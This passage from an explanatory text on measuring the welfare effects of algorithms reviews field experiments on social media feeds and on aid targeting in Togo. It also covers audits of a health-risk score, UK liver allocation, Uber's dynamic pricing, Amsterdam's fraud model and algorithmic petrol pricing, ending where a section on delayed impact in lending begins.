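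People may try to influence an AI's training even when they have nothing to gain. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had participants play the ultimatum game, and some knew that their choices would train an AI system. Those participants rejected more unfair offers than the others did, giving up money to teach the system to be fair, even when they would never encounter it themselves.

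A planner trained on these participants would overestimate how much people resist unfair treatment in ordinary life. This would make it worse at predicting how people will behave once the mechanism is in use, though the data may still help show what people think a fair rule would be. Researchers can estimate the error by telling only some participants, chosen at random, that their play will train the system, and then training separate clones on each group. If the two sets of clones lead to different mechanisms, the planner has learned partly from behavior that participants adopted to influence it.

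## Field experiments on algorithms in use

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to a new rule, leave the others with the old one, and compare the two groups. The participants are going about their ordinary lives, so their real friends, habits and money worries can affect how they respond.

### Why the evidence comes from feeds and aid

Most of the field evidence on learned rules and welfare concerns rules that rank social media posts or choose which poor people receive cash. Both allocate something scarce among very large numbers of people. Outsiders can also study them, because a researcher can rearrange a feed with a browser extension, without the platform's help, and a government that can't afford to pay everyone may welcome help choosing recipients.

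Feed and aid systems mostly learn to predict something, and their designers decide how to turn the predictions into an allocation. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted whether a user would engage with a post in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on it for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). By contrast, planners trained by reinforcement learning, such as the tax planner in *The AI Economist* and the redistribution planners trained on behavioural clones, learn the allocation itself by trying out many rules, usually on simulated participants.

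The experiments on Facebook, Twitter and cash transfers in Togo did not test a planner trained by reinforcement learning. In May 2026, Rosenfeld and Xu wrote that most studies still relied on simulated behaviour. Trials of social media feeds can show whether a score such as engagement is a good proxy for welfare, but not whether a planner that did well with simulated people would also do well with real people.

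### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers can test whether a feed serves its users by taking it away. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing. Many still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

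Two of these researchers helped to lead a much larger version before the 2020 US presidential election, in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited people who used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop using it for $25 a week. They paid 27% of them, chosen at random, to stay away for six weeks, and the rest to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same study. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

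| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 1,800 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 |
| Improvement, in standard deviations | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The 2018 sample size is an estimate based on the later team's remark that its own sample was about 20 times larger. The 0.09 comes from *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) and refers to a broader measure of wellbeing than the three questions used in 2020.

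These effects are small. The average psychological intervention in a review cited by Allcott and colleagues improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did. The Instagram result is also less certain than the Facebook one. It is statistically significant by the usual standard when tested alone, but not after the researchers adjust for the 61 outcomes they had planned to examine. The six-week group also received $125 more than the others, which might have improved some people's mood.

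The researchers tracked some participants' phones and found that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The 2020 experiment therefore mainly compared using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps, rather than with spending time with friends in person. It also could not isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, because people who deactivated their accounts also lost their friends' posts, groups and event invitations.

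### Where surveys and prices disagree

In 2017, the median American user wanted about $38 to give up Facebook for a month. People who leave are worse off by that measure but slightly better off by the survey measure. If the 2018 wellbeing index behaved like the life satisfaction question, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would be worth about £180 over four weeks at the Treasury's rate for a WELLBY. That conversion is crude, but no plausible exchange rate can reconcile the two measures, because they differ on whether Facebook helps or harms its users.

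One possible explanation is that people misjudge what life without Facebook would be like. In the 2018 experiment, participants put a lower price on Facebook after their time away, which Allcott and colleagues take as a sign that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus. But it isn't obvious which price is right. Suppose Nadia wants 40 pounds to leave for a month, and only 30 when researchers ask her again after a month away. She may have learned that she can do without Facebook, or she may have lost touch with the people who made it worth using. In the second case, the earlier price better describes what Facebook gave her. And unless her price falls below zero, Facebook still counts as a benefit by this measure.

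People may also want things that do not improve their mood. Following an election closely may make someone more anxious, and she may still prefer to know what is happening. If welfare means getting what one wants, the payment she would demand to leave a platform is a better measure of it than her mood, but if welfare means felt experience, her mood is the better measure. A collective trap explains why people would demand money to leave while others stay, but not why those who left this way felt better.

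The 2020 experiment provides little evidence about the most attached users, because it admitted only people who would leave for $25 a week. Someone who runs a support group on Facebook might want far more than that to leave, and might feel much worse afterward.

The price people put on access to a platform may also be too insensitive to detect changes within a feed. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-year experiment. Even with a sample of 53,083, it found no significant difference between users who saw ads and users who didn't in how much they valued Facebook.

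### Engagement compared with what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's engagement algorithm with 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants rated all the posts in random order, without advertisements, saying how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. Because each person rated both sets, differences between people could not distort the comparison.

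| Posts chosen for engagement, compared with the most recent posts | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

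Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent posts, and they felt both happier and angrier while reading the algorithm's choices. The algorithm clearly failed on politics, where it picked posts that people said they wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so a test based on time would not have revealed this failure.

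The researchers also put together a hypothetical feed based on people's stated preferences. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. These posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, and made readers happier.

The selection gave people more of what they asked for, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Political opponents lost some of their audience, an externality that is left out if we measure only each reader's satisfaction.

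When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, the selection contained much less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. This suggests that a planner could avoid some of the downside by scoring posts on more than satisfaction. But nobody used either feed. The researchers assembled them from about twenty posts per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, whereas a platform could choose from thousands. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged posts one at a time in a survey instead of scrolling past many of them as they normally would.

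### Rearranging real feeds

Other experiments changed the feeds that people were actually using, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some users chronological feeds and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days, and the gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, and found mixed effects on political opinions and no effect on hostility between parties.

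The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and ran longer. It invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms and tested three entries along with two of the organisers' own. A browser extension applied these five algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample contained 9,386 people, including 2,729 who kept the platforms' usual ranking.

| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
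|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not statistically significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not statistically significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not statistically significant |
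| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources | −0.044 |

Each ranking uses machine learning to judge posts, but people decided how to use those judgements, and their choices resemble a social welfare function. In Diverse Approval, a language model estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how valuable the average Republican and the average Democrat would find a post. The post's score was the lower of the two numbers, and it had to be at least 3. A post with estimates of 5 and 2 therefore failed, while a post with two 3s passed despite its lower total. This is the same criterion as judging a division of money by what the worst-off person gets.

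On average, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they became cooler towards their own. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform could reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement.

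The rankings had no detectable effect on users' wellbeing, as measured by the WHO-5 index. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, when asked whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, perhaps because news is often unpleasant and because people lost posts they valued. Although Add News did best on polarisation, it did not measurably improve users' knowledge of the news.

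Less hostility between parties may benefit a whole country, including people who never use social media. But polarisation is also a proxy, and the trial did not find that support for political violence fell or that empathy for the other side rose. It did find a small rise in general trust in other people. The evidence that the rankings reduced polarisation is not overwhelming. If they had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction and two earlier experiments found effects of a similar size.

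Ranking may still affect wellbeing even though the experiment found no effect. Even removing Facebook altogether changed people's emotional state by only 0.060 standard deviations, and the extension rearranged feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, so the comparison is probably fair, but the results may not apply to people who would refuse to install such an extension.

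### When hiding abuse made people feel worse

For six weeks, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide posts and comments that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The 664 participants used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. Some people in the comparison group saw everything, while others had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

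Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no effect, so a shorter feed alone does not explain the harm. Participants also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for those who saw more posts from ordinary people than from celebrities and organisations. The researchers suggest that the filter removed part of people's social lives along with the abuse. For example, someone may dislike seeing a cousin argue with a neighbour but still want to know about it.

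This result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the true effect could be quite small. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which shared software and three researchers with this trial, found no effect on wellbeing, although it moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them. But the symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main survey, and the effect was similar during and outside an election campaign.

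The researchers put the welfare cost at about $158 per person by converting symptoms into lost quality of life and valuing the loss at each participant's own income. Like unweighted willingness to pay, this method counts the same increase in anxiety as a larger loss for a richer person. It also covers only the person whose feed changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite evidence that reducing hateful content can prevent hate crimes, whose victims might not use the platform.

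### Choosing who gets cash in Togo

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send money to its poorest people but had no household data to identify them. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how machine learning helped. According to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, by the poverty research network J-PAL, the government wanted to concentrate on the least well-off people in the poorest of the country's 397 cantons. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues combined satellite images, phone records and traditional surveys. The surveys show how well off some people are, and a model learns which patterns of phone use go with poverty. It can then estimate the living standards of people nobody has interviewed.

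An exclusion error occurs when someone poor enough to qualify gets nothing. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021), the working paper on the same project, compares exclusion errors under several rules. The phone-based rule made 4% to 21% fewer than the geographic rules the government was considering, but 9% to 35% more than methods that need a complete register of households, which Togo did not have.

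If a geographic rule missed 500 of the 1,000 poorest people in a district, the phone-based rule would miss between 395 and 480. If the phone-based rule missed 450, a method using a full register would miss between about 333 and 413. Machine learning therefore improved on what Togo could otherwise do in an emergency, but it is a poor substitute for a register if a country has time to build one.

Exclusion errors measure whether money reaches the intended people, not how it affects them. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme in which the payments improved recipients' food security, mental health and view of their own economic position. This is good evidence that the cash helped, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from the way the model chose recipients, because the trial only compared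 people who received money with people who didn't.

The researchers also used machine learning to estimate recipients' welfare from phone records alone. These estimates did not show the gains that appeared in the surveys, although similar methods predict wealth and consumption well. A model that distinguishes rich people from poor people by habits that change slowly, such as how many contacts they have, can miss a real improvement over a few months. A planner that relied on the phone-based estimates would have rated the payments as doing little good and might have stopped them.

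Phone-based targeting may also become less accurate as people learn about it. If residents discover that frequent calls make them look richer, those who want the money have a reason to call less or use a second SIM card. People without phones have no way to get into the model's data.

### When one person's treatment changes another's outcome

Simple comparisons between treated and untreated people assume that treating one person doesn't affect the others. Statisticians call such effects interference, and they are common when a mechanism allocates something scarce, because giving more to one person may leave less for others.

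Suppose 100 sellers in a town's online market make a total of 1,000 sales a month. The platform tests a new ranking that gives half the sellers more prominent places, but buyers buy no more than before.

| Sellers with the new ranking | Sales per treated seller | Sales per untreated seller | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 1,000 |
| Half | 12 | 8 | 1,000 |
| All | 10 | – | 1,000 |

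In the experiment, treated sellers make 12 sales and the others 8, so the ranking appears to raise sales by 50%. But if the platform gives it to everyone, sales do not rise, because the treated sellers had taken customers from the rest.

Interference can also make an experiment understate a benefit. Suppose a calmer feed improves a user's mood by 0.1 points directly, and by a further 0.2 if all her friends have it too, because they write calmer posts. If half of everyone's friends are in the treated group, treated users gain 0.2 points and untreated users gain 0.1. The difference between the groups is 0.1, a third of the 0.3 points each user would gain if the whole platform adopted the feed.

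The browser-extension trials avoid most of this contamination because their participants are scattered among many millions of other users, but for the same reason they measure only the direct effect. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate from their design what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect polarisation would fall further, since users would share fewer divisive posts and politicians and journalists would have less reason to write them. That is plausible, but writers might equally learn to produce posts that satisfy the classifier without being constructive.

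The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as towns, schools or separate markets. In the sales example, the platform could give the new ranking to every seller in ten towns and to none in ten others. Both sets of towns would average 1,000 sales, and the apparent gain would disappear. If the platform also gave the new ranking to only half the sellers in some towns, it could detect the harm to the other half, who would make 8 sales each, compared with 10 for sellers in towns without the new ranking. Researchers could compare rules for targeting aid in the same way, using phone records in some districts and a geographic rule in others, then surveying poor people in both, including those who received nothing.

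Randomising groups costs precision, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. With groups of m people, a trial needs

1 + (m − 1) × r

times as many participants, where r is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same group. Suppose a trial covers 10,000 people in 20 towns of 500, and r is only 0.02. The formula gives about 11, so the trial is as informative as one that randomised about 900 separate people. More towns would help much more than more people in each town. This is a serious obstacle when the effects on wellbeing are as small as those of leaving Facebook.

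Groups also have to be fairly self-contained, and social networks seldom are. A student's friends may be at other universities, and Bursztyn and colleagues could not recruit enough students even within one campus. When a market has no natural borders, as in a national advertising auction, a platform can switch everyone between the old and new rules each week and compare the results. This works for effects that appear and fade quickly, such as price changes, but not for loneliness, trust or habits, which carry over into the next week.

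## Audits of systems in use

A field experiment needs someone who can vary the rules at random. Many mechanisms already apply to everyone and began without a comparison group, but researchers can still audit them. In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it in use against a stated standard.

An audit of welfare has five steps:

1. Name the outcome that the people affected care about, such as their health or what they earn in an hour.
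2. Find out what the system predicts or maximises.
3. Compare the outcome across groups of people whom the system treats alike.
4. Trace any gap to a choice the designers made.
5. Change that choice and measure again.

Theorems show that a score can mislead when it leaves something out, and an audit can find whether this has happened with a particular score and who was worse off as a result.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

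American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose those patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, health systems apply this product to 70 million patients a year.

The auditors judged the risk score by whether patients with the same score were equally sick. They obtained a teaching hospital's records for about 6,000 Black patients and 44,000 White patients, including scores, diagnoses, test results and bills. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

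The software predicted future costs well, but American hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose Ruth and Grace each have four chronic conditions. Ruth sees her doctors regularly, and her bills come to $9,000 a year. Grace can't leave work for appointments, so her bills come to $6,000. Even a perfect prediction of costs would give Ruth the higher score, so a more accurate model would not help Grace.

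*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated this by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The figure assumes the disparity is completely removed, so it doesn't predict what changing the algorithm's prediction target would achieve.

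To test that, they trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer on a score that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

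A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. This would probably make the true gap larger than the measured one. The auditors also found signs of uncontrolled illness in test results, which depend less on whether a doctor recorded a diagnosis. All these results concern who would be offered extra care, and the audit did not measure whether that care made anyone healthier.

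### Who gets the next liver

The United Kingdom has fewer donated livers than patients who need one. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering most livers from donors who had been declared brain-stem dead to named patients across the country. Before then, it offered them to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose which patient would receive the liver.

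NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains how it chose the new rule. In 2013 a working group set out to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. It recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, which is

expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

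Statistical models estimate both terms. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* lists 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor among the inputs. The calculation extended only five years ahead because there was little long-term data when the scheme began.

A five-year limit can reverse the ranking of two patients. Suppose Ravi, aged 30, would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while Tom, aged 65, would live 1 year without one and 12 with one.

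| Years counted | Ravi's benefit | Tom's benefit | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Tom |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | Tom |
| 15 | 12 | 11 | Ravi |
| No limit | 27 | 11 | Ravi |

The five-year rule leaves out 25 of the years Ravi would live with the liver. Extending the limit to ten years would not change the result, because Ravi comes first only if the limit is more than 14 years.

Clinical researchers tested the real score on the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit and on synthetic data. Older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease by the standard measures. The table gives the median predictions.

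| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the first row. The models predicted that older patients would die much sooner without a transplant, and the five-year limit meant that younger patients could not make up the difference by living longer after one. Some older patients could expect an offer when their disease was too mild to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. The researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. Comparable American and European schemes did not favour patients by age.

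In April 2025 seven patient organisations took these findings to an official review of the scheme. In a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they asked for the score to give more weight to years of life gained beyond the first five and to include quality of life, which it leaves out. One patient waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa. The score counts those years in full as survival, so they reduce the predicted benefit of a transplant as much as healthy years would.

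*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, an evaluation of the scheme's first two years, found that deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups. A planner who wants the fewest deaths in the next few years therefore has good reason to put Tom first. Whether the score is unfair to Ravi depends partly on whether the aim is to prevent early deaths, add years of life or relieve suffering.

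Later figures make the gain in survival less certain. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The share has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted transplants during part of that time, so comparing the years before and after the scheme began can't isolate the effect of the score.

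The operator updated the models' estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. According to the monitoring report, a September 2019 update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, this altered the number of patients who appeared as candidates. An auditor who read only the official policy would not have known about the change.

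PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's September 2025 response to a draft of the review, describes the main recommendations: the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, should score patients' needs with measures that could include quality of life, and should let patients appeal. The charity, which represents people with a liver disease often diagnosed in early adulthood, supports these changes and points out that some adjustments agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still describes transplant benefit as the basis for offering livers.

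### Uber drivers and their own records

Until 2023, Uber paid British drivers a fixed share of each fare, most recently 75%. It then introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records that drivers obtained under data protection law, which entitles people in Britain and the European Union to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, 258 drivers requested their records and shared them with the researchers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

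The researchers and drivers decided together what to measure, and their choice affected the result. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job to the end of the trip. An employment tribunal had also counted the time drivers spend waiting for jobs, and a driver at one of the workshops called the pay figure calculated that way "the real line".

| Definition of working time | Hourly pay, year before dynamic pricing | Hourly pay, year after | Change |
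|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

These figures account for inflation but not for the cost of fuel, insurance or repairs. Pay barely fell under Uber's definition but fell much more under the tribunal's, because drivers were spending more time unpaid between jobs. Among 114 drivers with data for both years, average hourly pay fell for 93 and rose for 21.

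Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had claimed, but this average counts every trip equally, and Uber took a higher share of expensive trips. Suppose Uber takes 20% of three £10 fares and 40% of one £40 fare. Its average share is 25%, but it keeps £22 of the £70 that passengers paid, or 31%. Uber's actual revenue after paying drivers rose from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour a driver was on a trip. The earlier figure comes from 2020 to early 2022, when the pandemic reduced demand, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

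Pay also became harder to predict. Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips and tested them on the next. A model trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023, but one trained on 2023 worked well on 2024. Much of what experienced drivers knew about which trips were worth taking probably no longer applied, a loss that average hourly pay would not show. Drivers could learn the new pattern in time.

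The audit has two main weaknesses, which Binns and colleagues acknowledge. The drivers in it had signed up with a campaigning organisation, and may have had more trouble than most of Uber's drivers in Britain, who number about 100,000. The number of drivers, passenger demand and traffic also changed at about the same time as the pricing, so the fall in hourly pay may have several causes, although the findings about how Uber divides each fare do follow directly from dynamic pricing.

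### A fraud model that failed its trial

Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. The city says in the Dutch government's algorithm register that it trained the model on past cases, using 15 pieces of data, and that an employee would check the applications the model flagged. The trial's stated purpose was to find out whether this way of working was better for residents.

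The Rainforest Journalism Fund summarises an investigation of the project by *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city found bias in its first tests and revised the model. It then tried the model on live applications and found that some biases remained, including one against women. It judged the system neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it.

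Most audits examine a system after it has spread, when it is hard to stop. Amsterdam repeated its test on new applicants before committing to its revised model, and found problems that the revision had not removed. A model that treats groups equally on old cases can still treat them unequally on new ones, because the new applicants differ or because the correction fitted chance patterns in the old data.

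Bias tests of this kind usually compare error rates between groups. If a model wrongly flags 8% of honest women and 4% of honest men, the city could pass the test by wrongly flagging 8% of both, which would help nobody. To find out whether residents benefit, the city also has to compare how many honest people the model and its caseworkers each send for investigation, and how much fraud each finds.

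### Harm that appears only in the whole market

Sometimes no single company's records would reveal the harm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studied German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. German stations must report every price change to the authorities in real time, so the researchers had every station's price history from 2016 to 2018.

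The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how much it changed them, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 30% of stations. Well-run stations might be both more profitable and more likely to buy the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which depends less on the individual manager.

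| Local market | Change in profit margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

Margins at fuel stations using pricing software rose only where their competitors also used it, which suggests that the software weakened competition. Prices in those markets rose by 4 cents per litre, or 2 euros on a 50-litre tank. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

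The way the stations reacted to each other may explain why margins rose. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents, and earn 120 euros. If one cuts its price by a cent and wins 300 litres from its rival, it earns 143 euros. If the rival matches the cut at once, it wins no customers and earns 110 euros. Assad and colleagues found that where both stations had adopted the software, they were more likely to respond immediately to a price cut, and the more expensive station was less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, so a test lasting a few months would have missed the increase.

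An auditor who inspected one fuel station's records would see a program that quickly matches its competitor's lower prices, which looks like healthy competition. The auditor would need data on the whole market to see that prices have stopped falling. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies broke competition law.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft by Assad put the increase in margins when both stations adopt at 28%, not 38%. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. They inferred which stations had adopted, and some stations may have changed their habits for other reasons.

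### Who can see what

These audits depended on different kinds of access, and each kind limits the questions an auditor can answer.

| Access | Example | What the auditor can see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | German petrol prices | What the system does in public | The system's target and inputs stay hidden |
| Data donated by users | Uber drivers | The company's records on those users | Volunteers may be unusual |
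| Records released on request | Amsterdam | Versions of the model and trial results | Private companies rarely have to comply |
| Internal review | Liver scheme monitoring | Potentially everything | The operator chooses the questions |
| Inspection by a regulator | Large platforms in the EU | Whatever the law allows it to demand | It needs expert staff and time |

Donated data can be detailed. Each Uber driver's request typically produced 40 to 45 files from the company's own systems. But the company still decides how the data is recorded. From February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare no longer contained it, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share for the following year. Getting the files often took complaints to regulators and legal help. Binns and colleagues therefore want regulation, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, to secure such data as well.

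That law places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Every year they must assess the serious risks from their services, including their ranking systems, and act to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm, which gives a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data through a national regulator to study these risks, but the detailed rules for such requests took effect only in October 2025. A separate provision covers data that is already public.

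Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. The auditors checked compliance with each legal duty, such as whether a company had carried out its risk assessment and offered users the required choices. This can expose a company that ignores its duties, but it is more like a check of accounts than the audit of the health-cost score. Access for researchers has been slow to follow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

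The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks that include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, but it does not require them to measure welfare, and it prescribes no survey, scale or comparison group. A platform could meet this duty by describing its safeguards, without checking whether its users, or the people its users affect, are better off. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring platforms to report a standard measure, such as the life satisfaction question, for random samples of users shown different rankings.

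### From disparities to effects

Audits find disparities more easily than effects. Suppose an audit finds that under a new rule, one group scores 8 on a measure of health and another scores 6. If both scored 5 under the old rule, the new one probably helped both groups, though unequally. If both scored 9, it may have harmed both. The gap of 2 can't distinguish these cases. Equal treatment doesn't prove benefit either, since a mechanism can treat groups equally and help none of them.

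Randomised tests, like those of social media feeds, separate the effect of a new rule from other changes by keeping some people under the old rule. Without such a test, an auditor can sometimes compare places where the operator introduced the rule at different times. Uber brought dynamic pricing to London in February 2023 and to the rest of Britain by that summer. Suppose hourly pay fell from £22 to £19 in London that spring, and from £18 to £16.50 in a city that still had the old system. Dynamic pricing can't have caused the second fall, so the auditor subtracts it from the first and attributes the remaining £1.50 to the new system. This assumes that pay in the two cities would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. The auditor also needs to know when each city switched, which Uber did not announce.

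Auditors could also compare patients just above and just below the cut-off, the 97th percentile of the health-cost score. The two groups are nearly alike, but the hospital automatically put forward only the higher-scoring one for extra care. If their health differs a year later, the extra care is the most likely reason, provided that doctors did not enrol many of the patients below the cut-off. The comparison measures the effect on patients near the cut-off, not on much sicker ones. It would still estimate how much a patient like Grace loses when the software does not select her, which the original audit did not do.

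## Following outcomes over time

An audit or trial covers a limited period, and a mechanism's effects may change afterwards. People may enjoy a new feed only because it is new. They also learn what the rules reward. This learning raised earnings in the repeated common-pool games, but it can lower them when the rules have a loophole. Some people get used to what they receive, and others leave. The mechanism changes too, because its operator retrains it on data that the earlier version helped produce.

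### Loans that lower credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of lending to show that a rule meant to help a group can harm it later. In the model, a bank lends to people whose credit scores are above a threshold. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default.

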